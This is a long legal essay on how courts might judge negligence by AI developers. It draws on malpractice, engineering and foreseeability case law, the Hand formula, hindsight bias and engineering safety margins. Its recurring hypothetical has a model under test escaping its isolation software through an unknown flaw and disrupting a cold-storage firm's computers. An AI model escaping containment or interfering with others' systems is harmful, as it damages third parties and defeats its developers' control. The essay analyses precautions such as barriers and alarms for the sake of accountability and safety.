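One of his examples, *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), came from outside medicine. Solicitors in Hong Kong followed the common local practice of handing over a buyer's money in return for the other solicitor's promise to send the documents later. The other solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council held that the practice was negligent because it carried an obvious risk that solicitors could easily have avoided.

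An English court using *Bolitho* might well have decided *Helling* the other way. The ophthalmologists could have explained that they chose 40 as the starting age because the disease is rare in younger people and the test gives many false alarms. An AI developer whose only explanation was that its competitors did the same would be in a weaker position, even if the court treated it as a professional.

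### The American retreat from medical custom

In a 2000 article that Choi cites, Philip Peters argued that American courts were gradually replacing deference to medical custom with the ordinary test of reasonable care. Choi notes that many commentators have wanted to abolish the separate malpractice standard. If that standard means only that a doctor must have the skill of a competent doctor, ordinary negligence law already requires that.

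In 2024 the members of the American Law Institute approved a restatement of medical malpractice law that moves some way in this direction. It requires reasonable medical care, defined as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers would regard as competent in the circumstances. That standard can differ from what those providers usually do, because doctors can recognise that a common habit falls short of competent practice. Accepted practice still carries great weight, but a jury may sometimes find it inadequate. Courts do not have to follow a restatement, and many states have their own malpractice statutes, so the change will be uneven.

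AI developers who seek the professional standard are therefore asking for a protection that American law has been weakening for doctors.

### How courts judge engineers

Engineers are a closer comparison to AI developers than doctors are, and a plaintiff would want AI developers to adopt engineers' practices. When a client sues an engineer or architect over a design, courts commonly ask whether the defendant used the skill and care of a competent member of the profession. In *City of Mounds View v. Walijarvi* (1978), water got into the basement of a city hall extension, and the city sued its architects. The Minnesota Supreme Court refused to hold that the architects had guaranteed a perfect result. It reasoned that architects, engineers, doctors and lawyers work in inexact sciences and must provide for random factors they cannot measure precisely. Clients can therefore expect reasonable care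 and competence, but not infallibility.

Under this reasoning, surprises will happen, and preparing for them is part of the job. It would give little support to an engineer who made no allowance for what he could not measure.

Courts have deferred less to engineers than to doctors. Choi writes that courts have "deprofessionalized" architects and engineers by second-guessing expert opinion and applying ordinary reasonable care. Engineers who design products get even less deference. Someone who falls from a badly designed ladder usually sues the manufacturer, and the cases in Hurwitz and Lu's survey show that following an industry standard seldom settles such a claim.

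Licences, codes and expert witnesses each contribute something different:

- A licence shows that the engineer has met a minimum level of education and experience, and can bring procedural protection. New Jersey, for example, requires an early affidavit from a qualified expert in a malpractice suit against a licensed engineer, architect or doctor. But most states let engineers who work for manufacturers practise without a licence.
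- A technical code gives the court a written requirement to compare with the design, so the case depends less on which expert is more persuasive. A code of ethics is usually too general for that.
- An expert witness supplies the evidence of competent practice and, where the court applies ordinary reasonable care, may also say that the usual practice was poor and that a better design was feasible.

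AI developers have few of the features of a profession, such as licensing and a binding code of conduct. Software engineering never became a licensed occupation in most of the United States. The national body that sets engineering licence examinations introduced one for software in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it. In *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), a federal court declined to recognise a malpractice claim against computer consultants, partly because they had no licensing system or binding professional code that would give clients reason to place special trust in them.

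### Choi's three conditions

Choi argues that the professional standard should depend on whether three conditions all hold, rather than on licensing: practitioners must use considerable judgement because the science is uncertain, that uncertainty makes bad outcomes unavoidable, and society needs the service anyway. He compares AI with early aviation. The first Restatement of Torts, in 1938, classed flying as ultrahazardous, which made operators strictly liable for crashes. Its reasons were that pilots could not control aircraft as reliably as drivers controlled cars, that a crash could do serious harm, and that flying was not yet common or essential.

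On the first condition, Choi finds that AI work depends less on judgement than conventional software development does. AI modellers use largely standard software and leave most of the rest to training. They often use trial and error to choose the settings that control how a model learns, and no theory predicts the best values. But the range of sensible choices is fairly narrow, and much of the data collection and labelling is routine.

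He also thinks that AI testing can give courts more objective evidence than software testing. A developer can hold back part of its data, run the trained model on it and measure how often the model is right. Because the model is a smooth mathematical function, these tests also provide some evidence about inputs that fall between the ones tested. In conventional software, a fault can be on any one of an enormous number of paths, and testing the other paths will not reveal it.

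These measurements help least with unforeseen hazards. Choi acknowledges that the standard measurements rely on known data, that systems often perform worse in use than in tests, and that malicious inputs can produce strange behaviour. A developer whose system has an excellent accuracy score may still have no evidence about an escape route it never tested for.

The second condition is easier to satisfy. A model only approximates the world, so even competent modellers will produce some that cause harm. The third condition was the weak one when Choi wrote in early 2024. He saw AI services mostly as improvements to existing services that the public could do without. He also asked why courts should trust an occupation to govern itself when many of its most prominent members were warning that it could not. His conclusion assigns a different standard to each situation:

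- Strict liability is most appropriate for now, because AI can do serious and unavoidable harm without yet being an essential service.
- The professional standard should apply once society depends on AI, but only to the parts of the work where experts cannot agree and must use their judgement.
- Ordinary reasonable care should apply, also once society depends on AI, wherever experts can agree on baseline standards.

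Choi's assessment of the third condition has become outdated fastest, because businesses and the public now use AI far more. That weakens the case for strict liability, but wide use does not make every frontier model essential. If a company could have delayed a risky test for a month with little harm to anyone else, it is hard to see why an essential-service argument should protect the test.

In an essay later the same year, Choi was more favourable to the professional standard. He wrote that it was arguably a better fit for AI because practice was changing rapidly and one rule would be hard to apply to so many kinds of developer and use. It would also make AI experts explain in court what they considered customary. He suggested that the field compile a list of its worst practices, as organisations have done in cybersecurity, so that courts could at least condemn conduct that nobody defends.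 Such a list would cover a developer that ran dangerous tests with no isolation, but probably not one that used one barrier when it needed two.

### No licence, shared training or settled practice

One objection to treating AI developers as professionals is that they lack what people expect of a profession. They don't need a licence to train a model, and no professional body can bar them from practising. They come from computer science, mathematics, physics and other fields, and some are self-taught.

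Choi replies that doctors and lawyers had weak training and little shared ethics when courts first gave them the professional standard, and that many other occupations have since developed solid training and shared ethics without getting that standard. This answers the objection about licences and training well, though the current Restatement's volume on economic harm does use such traits to define a profession.

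Recognizing several schools of thought is a much weaker answer when there is no settled practice. A jury cannot decide whether a developer departed from custom unless a custom exists. Medicine may have several schools of thought on a treatment, but each normally has practitioners who have tried it on many patients and can testify about the results. If five AI companies each contain their tests differently and change their methods with every model, treating each company as a school of thought would let it set its own legal standard.

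In a 2024 Jotwell review of Choi's article, law professor Rebecca Crootof uses OpenAI to show how the choice of standard could affect liability. In March 2023, the company described many of its model's risks and its efforts to reduce them. A jury applying ordinary reasonable care could find those efforts insufficient or the release too broad, but under the professional standard OpenAI could plausibly argue that it was doing more than most comparable companies, and therefore more than custom required.

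Crootof also points out that Choi's conditions depend on vague words such as "substantial", "serious" and "essential". Juries often interpret vague words, but here a judge would interpret them when choosing the standard, and that choice could bind later courts even after the technology had changed. She suggests that courts need not pick one standard for everything a developer does. Even a pharmacist, for example, may face the ordinary test for accidentally filling a prescription with the wrong drug.

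That suggestion is the most useful one for the cold-storage case. Choosing a learning rate for a new model may deserve deference, because no outsider knows the right value. Deciding how much to spend on isolating a test environment is closer to a business decision about a known kind of safeguard, and computer security experts could assess it. Choi has argued separately that conventional software developers should count as professionals, so on his view the engineers who wrote the isolation software might have a claim to deference even if the AI modellers did not. That claim would be stronger for the engineers' judgement in writing the software than for a manager's decision not to pay for a second layer.

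### The effect on borrowed engineering practice

Under strict liability, the cold-storage firm would not need to prove breach, so it could win without any evidence of engineering practice. That practice would still matter to the developer's managers and insurers, who would want to prevent escapes.

The practices of other industries are most likely to influence the standard of care if AI developers are held to ordinary reasonable care. An engineer from another industry could explain how an independent barrier works, what it costs and which unforeseen hazards it has contained. The developer could answer that the comparison is poor, or that the barrier would not have contained this model, and the jury would weigh the evidence.

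Under a traditional professional standard, the same engineer's evidence would carry much less weight. The jury would need to hear from people who know what AI developers do, and if AI developers generally did not use independent barriers, the defendant would normally win. A practice borrowed from another field would count only once enough AI developers had adopted it to make it customary among them. That would give developers who disliked the precaution a reason to delay adopting it.

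*Bolitho* and *Helling* would also let the plaintiff argue that the developers' usual practice was inadequate. If developers had never considered the risk of an escape, an English judge could find that their practice lacked a logical basis, and other industries' experience would help to show what they had overlooked. A Washington court could require the precaution if it were simple and harmless enough. Neither argument is easy to win, since Browne-Wilkinson expected such findings to be rare and *Helling* concerned one inexpensive test.

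### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce statement

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce gave English lawyers fuller guidance by publishing a legal statement on unintended harm caused by AI. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) describes the taskforce as supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, in consultation with a wider group of experts. It is not law, but English judges have adopted earlier taskforce statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

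The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce keeps the existing test for professionals who use AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises this test as whether the professional acted as a reasonable body of the profession would have acted. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) likewise concludes that "Bolam still applies" to doctors. A professional may be negligent for choosing an unsuitable system, failing to investigate a new one, or failing to check a system's outputs.

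In some circumstances, a professional may also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce's example is a radiologist who misses a cancer that an AI system could have detected. Under *Bolam*, though, a radiologist who works without AI should not be found negligent as long as a responsible body of radiologists does the same and can give good reasons for it.

Most of the discussion of AI developers that A&O Shearman reports is about whether they owe a duty of care at all. The developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe one if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe one for harm from uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested properly. Pinsent Masons reports that the taskforce also considered developers of more autonomous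 systems more likely to be liable.

A radiologist's professional status therefore does not make the developer of her software a professional. A hospital's AI supplier could not defend its testing by showing that doctors commonly bought the product. It would need evidence of how competent developers test such products, and the court would still have to decide how far to defer to that practice. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, discussing the January 2026 draft, notes the difficulty of judging whether programming was careful when the system is opaque even to its developers.

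The taskforce thought it "not impossible" that a developer who released a system without suitable safeguards could be liable for creating a source of danger if someone misused it. It expected such cases to be rare, and compared the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some buyers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misusing an AI model could do far more serious and widespread harm than misusing a knife.

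In the cold-storage case, unlike these examples, the model escaped while the developer was testing it, and no customer or criminal misused it. The developer could not blame someone else's unexpected use, but it could still argue that it had no reason to foresee this route of escape or harm to this particular firm.

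## Whether a developer can be negligent about a hazard nobody had identified

The developer in the cold-storage case can also argue that, whatever its competitors do, it was not negligent if nobody had identified the flaw in the isolation software. Negligence is a failure to guard against harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and the developer could not have weighed an unidentified risk or compared it with the cost of a precaution. Holding it liable anyway would make it pay for bad luck, which is in effect strict liability. If this argument is right, a plaintiff can never prove breach by pointing to missing protection against unforeseen hazards.

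### Invisible cracks in *Roe v Minister of Health*

The best-known authority for the objection is *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a decision of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. On 13 October 1947 two men had minor operations at a Chesterfield hospital. Each received a spinal anaesthetic, which left him permanently paralysed from the waist down.

The hospital had begun storing its sealed glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, because a needle might pick up germs from the outside of the glass. The trial judge found that phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew that phenol in an ampoule would be a "terribly serious danger", and he inspected every ampoule for cracks before using it. Neither he nor competent anaesthetists generally knew that an invisible crack could let phenol in. The first warning to the profession in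 Britain came in a textbook published in 1951.

The men lost. Lord Justice Denning said the court must not look at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". But he added that a hospital that kept using the method after the textbook's warning could not complain if a court found it negligent.

The defence conceded that dyeing the phenol a deep colour would probably have exposed the contamination. Some other hospitals did this, but Dr Graham had never heard of it. He would only have had to ask a nurse to add the dye, and Lord Justice Somervell counted how little the precaution required in the doctor's favour. Dr Graham had every reason to protect his patients and would have given up almost nothing by ordering the dye, so he most likely didn't order it because he had no idea it might help.

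*Roe* is therefore less favourable to plaintiffs than the famous line about spectacles suggests. The dye would have revealed the phenol however it got into the anaesthetic, so it was the kind of general safeguard an engineer might recommend for AI testing. The court excused its absence because Dr Graham reasonably believed that careful inspection removed the danger. A developer could rely on *Roe* if it had equally good grounds for believing that one barrier was enough. Those grounds are hard to find for isolation software, because researchers regularly discover new flaws in it and models such as Claude Mythos Preview can now do so too.

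### The kind of harm and the path to it

A defendant can be negligent without having foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen left an open manhole unattended during a tea break, covered by a tent and surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, began playing there. A lamp fell into the hole and broke, and paraffin vapour exploded, severely burning the eight-year-old.

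The experts agreed that nobody would have expected the lamp to explode, and the Scottish courts rejected the claim for that reason. The House of Lords reversed their decision. The workmen should have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp, and Lord Reid held that it was no defence that "a known source of danger" had behaved unpredictably. Lord Jenkins thought it could not be right for the boy to recover damages if he tipped burning paraffin over himself but not if the lamp exploded in his face.

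Nine months later the Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963) the other way. A factory hardened metal parts in a bath of molten sodium cyanide at 800 degrees Centigrade. The bath had an asbestos-cement cover, of a kind that factories in England and the United States had used for over twenty years. When someone knocked the cover into the liquid, nobody was alarmed, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned the plaintiff. Later experiments showed that the cover material gives off water above 500 degrees, and the water turns to steam.

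The trial judge accepted that the employer was not to blame for its ignorance about the cover. He still held the employer liable, reasoning that everyone knew some substances would explode at that heat and that it should therefore have taken every possible precaution to keep them out of the bath. The Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning. Lord Justice Diplock pointed out that the whole purpose of the bath was to have things put into it. On the trial judge's view, the employer would have to pay for any explosion, however carefully it had checked that a substance was safe.

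The plaintiff also relied on *Hughes*, since a splash from the falling cover was foreseeable and would have burned him too. The court replied that an eruption caused by a chemical change was a different kind of accident from a splash.

The two decisions are hard to reconcile by asking what kind of accident happened. The House of Lords treated an exploding lamp as another way of getting burned, while the Court of Appeal refused to treat erupting liquid as a large splash. Diplock gave a better reason for distinguishing them. The Post Office had already been careless towards the boy when it left the manhole unguarded. Letting the cover slip into the bath was careless only if the splash could hit someone. Any splash would have travelled about a foot, and none touched the plaintiff. According to *Doughty v Turner Ltd*, a case summary on the website Swarb, in 2004 the Privy Council doubted the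 Court of Appeal's decision.

The cold-storage firm would rely on *Hughes*. Developers isolate models under test because an escaped model might interfere with other people's computers, which is what happened here. The undiscovered flaw would then be like the paraffin vapour, an unexpected cause of an expected harm. The developer might answer that it had foreseen stolen data but not spoiled food. But if it should have foreseen that a model's code could shut down other people's machines, it doesn't matter that it didn't foresee what was in them.

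American courts can reason in much the same way. In *Kinsman Transit* (1964), a ship broke loose on the Buffalo River, hit a drawbridge and helped create an ice dam that flooded the land upstream. The Second Circuit upheld liability even though nobody could have predicted that exact sequence.

Under *Hughes*, a defendant can be liable even if no test would have revealed how the harm would come about, because the missing precaution in that case was a watchman, who would have kept the boys away from the lamp regardless of what it could do. The plaintiff must still show that the defendant was careless about some danger it could foresee.

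### Small risks and easy precautions

A defendant may have thought of a danger and dismissed it as very unlikely. The Privy Council dealt with this situation after a fire in Sydney Harbour led to two lawsuits with opposite results.

In October 1951 the engineers of a ship called the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil into a harbour. Two days later the oil caught fire, probably because hot metal from welding at a nearby wharf fell on a burning or flammable object floating in it. The wharf's owner sued first and lost. In *Overseas Tankship (U.K.) Ltd. v Morts Dock & Engineering Co. Ltd* (1961), the Privy Council had to accept the trial judge's finding that the defendant could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water.

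The owners of two ships at the wharf then sued and won in *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)* (1966). The trial judge in their case found that the *Wagon Mound*'s officers would have regarded a fire as possible, though only in very exceptional circumstances. The Privy Council explained that the wharf owner had had little reason to prove the fire foreseeable in the earlier case. Its own manager had let the welding resume after people assured him that it was safe. If the ship's engineers should have foreseen a fire, perhaps he should have too, and a plaintiff's own carelessness was then a complete defence in New South Wales. An AI developer that wins one case because nobody proved a hazard foreseeable could likewise lose the next if another plaintiff brings better evidence.

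The Privy Council held that a reasonable person ignores a small but real risk only for a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it. In the earlier case of *Bolton v. Stone*, a cricket ball injured a woman on a quiet road. Balls had reached the road about six times in 28 years, and the House of Lords held that the club could reasonably disregard so small a risk. The ship's engineer had no valid reason to ignore the risk, because stopping the oil cost nothing, the spill was illegal, and the lost oil was itself expensive.

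The low cost of the precaution counted against the engineer but had counted in Dr Graham's favour, because a competent ship's engineer ought to have known that the oil could burn, while a competent anaesthetist in 1947 had no reason to know about invisible cracks. Failing to take a cheap precaution is negligent only if the defendant should have recognised the risk.

*Wagon Mound No. 2* therefore helps the cold-storage firm if developers consider the danger remote, but not if no competent developer would have thought of it. Like *Helling*, it gives more support for requiring a cheap alarm than for requiring an expensive second barrier.

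### The duty to test

A company can remain ignorant of a hazard by not looking for it, a problem the Fifth Circuit addressed in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). Clarence Borel, who died before his case came to trial, had worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 until asbestosis, a lung disease, disabled him in 1969.

The court held each manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert. A manufacturer had to keep up with scientific research and test its own product, and the more dangerous the product was, the more research the manufacturer had to do. Doctors had identified asbestosis in textile workers in the 1920s and reported cases in insulation workers by 1934. The evidence indicated that none of these manufacturers had tested how its products affected the people installing them.

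The jury in *Borel* found most of the defendants negligent but also found Borel careless, and the court affirmed a judgment based on strict liability for failure to warn, not negligence. However, the court said that in warning cases the foreseeability requirement coincides with due care in negligence, so its account of the duty to test applies to both negligence and strict liability.

The duty covers only dangers that are reasonably foreseeable or scientifically discoverable. Defendants in a later California asbestos case (published in the legal database SCOCAL) pleaded the state-of-the-art defence, arguing that even people at the forefront of science could not have known about the danger when the products were sold.

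An unsuitable test can also miss a discoverable danger. As the Fifth Circuit recounted, a 1945 survey of insulation workers in American navy shipyards found only three cases of asbestosis and described the work as relatively safe. But 95 per cent of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. Similarly, a developer that tests a model in one-hour sessions learns little about what it might do during a week of unsupervised work.

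If no test available at the time would have shown a hazard, the developer did not breach its duty to test by missing it. But an expert developer should know roughly what its tests cannot detect. If one-hour test sessions cannot reveal problems that develop over a week, the developer has a reason to monitor longer runs or limit what the model can access during them, even though it cannot predict what problem might appear.

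The duty to test also helps answer Ramakrishnan's concern that liability will discourage developers from investigating new risks, because a developer cannot plead ignorance of a risk that reasonable testing would have revealed. The answer is only partial because the plaintiff has to prove what a test would have found when nobody ran it.

### Three states of knowledge

Calling a hazard "unforeseen" obscures how much the developer knew about it. There are three possibilities:

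- The developer knows of the hazard. For example, a chatbot may encourage a suicidal user to harm himself. Ramakrishnan cites several recent lawsuits against chatbot companies, including *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, and legislatures have begun to respond to suicides that chatbots allegedly caused.
- The developer knows of the class of hazard but not the instance. For example, a model may escape through a flaw in its isolation software, and nobody knows which flaw. This describes the cold-storage case.
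- The developer does not know of the class. For example, suppose a company trains a model on lists of numbers written by another model, and the new model picks up the old one's habit of giving dangerous advice, at a time when no researcher has suspected that numbers could carry such a habit.

A developer should take precautions aimed specifically at a known hazard. A company that knows its chatbot may harm suicidal users, for example, needs to test for that behaviour and respond to it rather than rely on general caution alone.

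Courts can most reasonably require general preparation when the developer knows the class of hazard but not the specific instance. Experts can then roughly estimate the probability of harm by studying how often isolation software has failed and how often a second barrier has stopped the intruder. They can also name a precaution that works against most hazards in the class. For example, a developer can see the need for an alarm on unexplained outgoing traffic without predicting which flaw a model will use.

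It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the class of hazard. The developer will say that it could not have foreseen this particular flaw in this particular program, but if a court accepts that description, almost every accident becomes unforeseeable. The plaintiff will say that everyone knows AI can be dangerous, which would make almost every accident foreseeable. The trial judge in *Doughty* described the class too broadly when he reasoned from the fact that some substances explode to a duty to keep out anything that might explode.

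A workable test is whether the class of hazard is narrow enough for a developer to choose precautions against it. "A model may escape through a software flaw" meets this test because a developer can respond with barriers, alarms and limits on network access. "AI may surprise us" is too broad, since it gives no reason to choose one precaution over another or to stop adding them. Diplock's objection in *Doughty*, that a bath for hardening metal is useless if nothing may go into it, does not apply to the escape example, because a developer can still test a model behind two barriers.

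A court cannot fairly require a developer to prepare specifically for an unknown class of hazard, because nobody could say what preparation to make. Precautions against known classes may still happen to protect against an unknown one. But if the developer carelessly left out such a precaution, *Doughty* suggests that it would not be liable for a harm wholly different in kind from the one the precaution was meant to prevent. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine could make it easier to get such a case to a jury, and an earlier incident can show that a previously unknown class of hazard has become known.

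Developers will probably claim that a class of hazard was unknown more often than it really was. In the numbers example, only the way the model acquired the habit of giving dangerous advice was new. Dangerous advice is a familiar hazard, and the developer should have tested the finished model for it, whatever its source. If ordinary tests would have caught the problem, the court need not ask whether anyone could have foreseen that numbers would transmit it.

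### The Hand formula when the probability is unknown

Even for a known class of hazard, the developer may have no reliable probability to put into the Hand formula. It can instead calculate how much a precaution would have to reduce the probability of harm to justify its cost. If the precaution costs B and the harm would be L, the break-even reduction is B ÷ L.

Suppose that a precaution costs $5 million and might prevent a disaster that would do $10 billion of damage. (All the figures in this calculation are invented for illustration.) Then:

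$5 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points

The Hand formula requires the precaution if it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than 1 in 2,000. The jury has to decide only whether the precaution would have done so, not exactly how likely the disaster was. The answer can be clear even when experts disagree. If their estimates of the reduction ranged from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50, every estimate would exceed the threshold.

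More often, the range will include the break-even point. The developer's expert might put the reduction at 1 in 100,000, which makes the precaution worth $100,000, a fiftieth of its cost. The plaintiff's expert might say 1 in 100, which makes it worth $100 million, twenty times its cost. Neither could easily prove the other wrong, because a disaster of this kind may never have happened.

Breaking the estimate into parts shows which part is mostly guesswork. Suppose that a model has a 2 per cent chance of escaping during a year of tests, that 1 escape in 20 would lead to the disaster, and that a second barrier would stop half of all escapes, including half of the disastrous ones. The barrier then reduces the chance of disaster by 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0005, which is exactly the break-even figure. Records of past tests might support the first number, and experiments with the barrier might support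 the third, but the second is close to a pure guess. If 1 escape in 10 would lead to the disaster, the barrier is worth $10 million and the developer should have built it. If the figure is 1 in 40, the barrier is worth $2.5 million and the developer could reasonably leave it out.

The size of the harm is also a guess. If the harm is $1 billion, the break-even reduction rises to 0.5 percentage points, and if it is $100 billion, the reduction falls to 0.005. A plaintiff who is allowed to assume a large enough harm can therefore justify almost any precaution.

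One way to check such claims is to add them up. If an expert says that each of 100 missing precautions would have removed 0.05 percentage points of risk on top of the others, she implies that the original risk was at least 5 per cent, and she will have to defend that figure under cross-examination. Precautions also overlap, so a third barrier removes less risk when a second is already in place.

When the evidence is evenly balanced, the plaintiff loses, because she has the burden of proof. The cold-storage firm could respond by citing a remark in *Borel* that each manufacturer must show its own conduct was proportionate to its duty. If other courts applied this to AI developers, a company that had never estimated the risk would struggle to show this. But *Borel* concerned a danger that doctors had documented for decades, and courts may hesitate to apply the remark where experts can only guess.

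### Hindsight bias

Jurors make these guesses after the accident, so they may be influenced by hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an event has happened, that it was more likely than it seemed beforehand. A juror who has just heard how the model escaped may find it hard to see a 1-in-2,000 chance as small.

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) reports an experiment on hindsight bias based on the flooding in *Kinsman Transit*. One group saw the evidence as an administrative hearing held before any flood, and decided whether a city should pay for precautions. Other participants saw parallel evidence as a trial held after the flood, and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking those precautions.

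Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 24 per cent of participants who did not know about the flood said the city should hire people to tend the bridge over the winter. Among those who did know, 56.9 per cent said it should have done so. Participants who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of how likely it had been. Most participants without that knowledge would therefore have advised the city to leave the bridge untended, and most of those with it faulted the city for doing so.

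Warning the jurors did not seem to help. Stetson University's *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes another group who saw the trial, in which a judge cautioned them at the end about judging an event's likelihood once they knew it had happened. The 56.9 per cent figure covers both this group and the one that received no caution. In *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) is more hopeful about instructing jurors, and a warning may work better if it comes before they have formed a view of the case.

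The experiment's participants were not real jurors judging a real defendant. The two groups also differed in more than their knowledge of the flood, because the people at the hearing were choosing a policy while the people at the trial were assigning blame. Still, the gap between the groups is large enough to matter in a case that depends on a guess about probability. Hindsight may also distort judgments of foreseeability, because once an escape route is known, the class it belongs to looks obvious.

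The outcome is sometimes relevant. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticises courts for being inconsistent about whether an outcome is evidence of how probable it was or of how well the defendant made its decision. Suppose experts think it equally likely that a certain type of test leads to an escape once in 10 runs or once in 1,000, and the next run leads to an escape. It is then rational to conclude that the higher rate is about 99 per cent likely to be the true one. But before the run, a reasonable developer would have averaged the two rates and put the chance of an escape at about 5 per cent. The jury should judge the developer by that figure, not by the 10 per cent rate that is now almost certain. The outcome is more relevant if the parties disagree about which rate the evidence available at the time supported.

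A developer can give the jury a better starting point by recording its estimate and reasons before the test. In the $5 million example, a note explaining why the precaution would lower the risk by less than 1 in 2,000 would show what the company knew and how carefully it had thought. If the reasoning was poor, the note would be strong evidence for the plaintiff.

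## Safety margins as a legal benchmark

A plaintiff could argue that a careful AI developer keeps a safety margin, as engineers do for hazards whose probability they cannot estimate. The developer will then ask how large its margin should have been, which other industries decide in different ways.

### How engineers choose the size of a margin

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airliner designers to apply a factor of safety of 1.5 to the limit load, unless another rule specifies otherwise (*Code of Federal Regulations*, Section 25.303; FAA, 2010). The limit load is the largest load expected in service. If that load is 100 tonnes for a wing, the wing must hold 150 tonnes without breaking.

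The extra 50 tonnes of strength allows for an unusually violent gust, a weak batch of metal or a mistake in the stress calculations, but not for a fault in the flight-control software. The figure of 1.5 seems to come more from experience than from any calculation of probability. American designers were using it by the 1930s, and it has lasted because aeroplanes built to it very rarely break up under load. Engineers can also measure a wing's actual margin by bending it in a test rig until it snaps.

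Nuclear plants rely on defence in depth, a series of barriers that each work if another fails. Sealed metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. If two barriers each fail once in 100 emergencies, and for unrelated reasons, both will fail only once in 10,000. The second barrier adds much less if one event, such as a flood that stops every pump, can defeat both. No formula sets the number of barriers, so it depends largely on engineers' judgement.

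The accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 shows why this approach suits unforeseen hazards. Part of the reactor core melted. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) attributes this mainly to inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room, a problem the leading study of reactor risk had not included. The containment building still kept in most of the radioactive material because it worked regardless of why the core had melted.

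In NASA-funded work, Benjamin and colleagues tried to quantify the risks that analysts miss. To estimate the chance of losing a spacecraft, analysts list possible accidents and add up their probabilities, so any accident missing from the list is treated as having zero probability. For the Space Shuttle, the researchers used a later study that recalculated the risk of past flights using knowledge gained from two fatal accidents. That study put the chance of losing the crew on the first flight at about 1 in 12, while one early analysis had put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Just before the 25th flight, on which *Challenger* broke up, the real risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time.

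From this and other launch records, they suggested how large the missing risk is likely to be in comparison with the known risk:

| Missing risk ÷ known risk | Conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | Shuttle and three rocket families after 125 flights |
| About 1 | New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | Delta rocket |
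| About 2 | Moderate time pressure with cost and schedule at least equal to safety, or new technology under heavier pressure with safety first | Atlas rocket; Shuttle, had safety come first |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | Shuttle |
| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond existing knowledge, extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule | Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets |

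Suppose an agency will accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew. If the unknown risk is four times the known risk, the total risk is five times the known risk, so the agency should approve the flight only if the known risk is no more than 1 in 500.

These ratios are guidelines, not a NASA requirement, and most of the evidence comes from spaceflight. The figure of about 1 is also more cautious than the Delta record behind it, which showed almost no missing risk at the start. Nuclear power gives some independent support, since the world's reactors had three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, four times the rate that the 1975 study of reactor risk predicted. However, three accidents are too few to support a firm conclusion.

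The table's conditions could be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer because they are facts that juries can find. Emails and schedules would show whether an AI company was racing a competitor and whether it put its release date ahead of safety. But the ratio has to multiply a known risk, and AI developers seldom have a reliable figure for that risk.

Developers would also struggle to justify using the ratio of zero. In the launch records, the total risk halved roughly every 40 flights because engineers removed the cause of each failure they saw. A company that replaces its model several times a year might never build an equivalent record, unless a court accepted that each new model was essentially the same system as the old one.

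### The dose limits in *In re TMI*

No court has yet decided whether an AI developer kept a large enough safety margin. The closest case followed the Three Mile Island accident, when more than 2,000 people sued over injuries they blamed on the radiation. Both sides agreed that federal regulations mattered but disagreed about which ones set the standard of care.

The operators relied on dose limits. The rules in force in 1979 allowed a member of the public to receive up to 0.5 rem a year (a rem measures radiation by its effect on the body) and separately limited the concentration of radioactive material leaving the site. The plaintiffs relied on a further duty, which engineers call ALARA, to keep exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" in light of technology, cost and the public benefit of nuclear power. ALARA works like a margin because it requires an operator to keep exposure as far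 below the limit as is reasonable.

The trial judge combined the two. An operator that kept its releases below low design targets could not be liable, and one that exceeded the regulatory limit on concentrations had breached its duty. If releases fell in between, the plaintiffs could win by proving the operator had not used its best efforts to reduce them.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this scheme in *In re TMI*. Writing for the court, Scirica (1995) held that the limits alone defined the duty of care. He relied partly on the text of the regulations, which said that the numerical targets for ALARA "are not to be construed as radiation protection standards". The regulations also let a plant keep operating above those targets as long as it stayed within the limits. He acknowledged some ambiguity in the regulatory history but did not find it persuasive.

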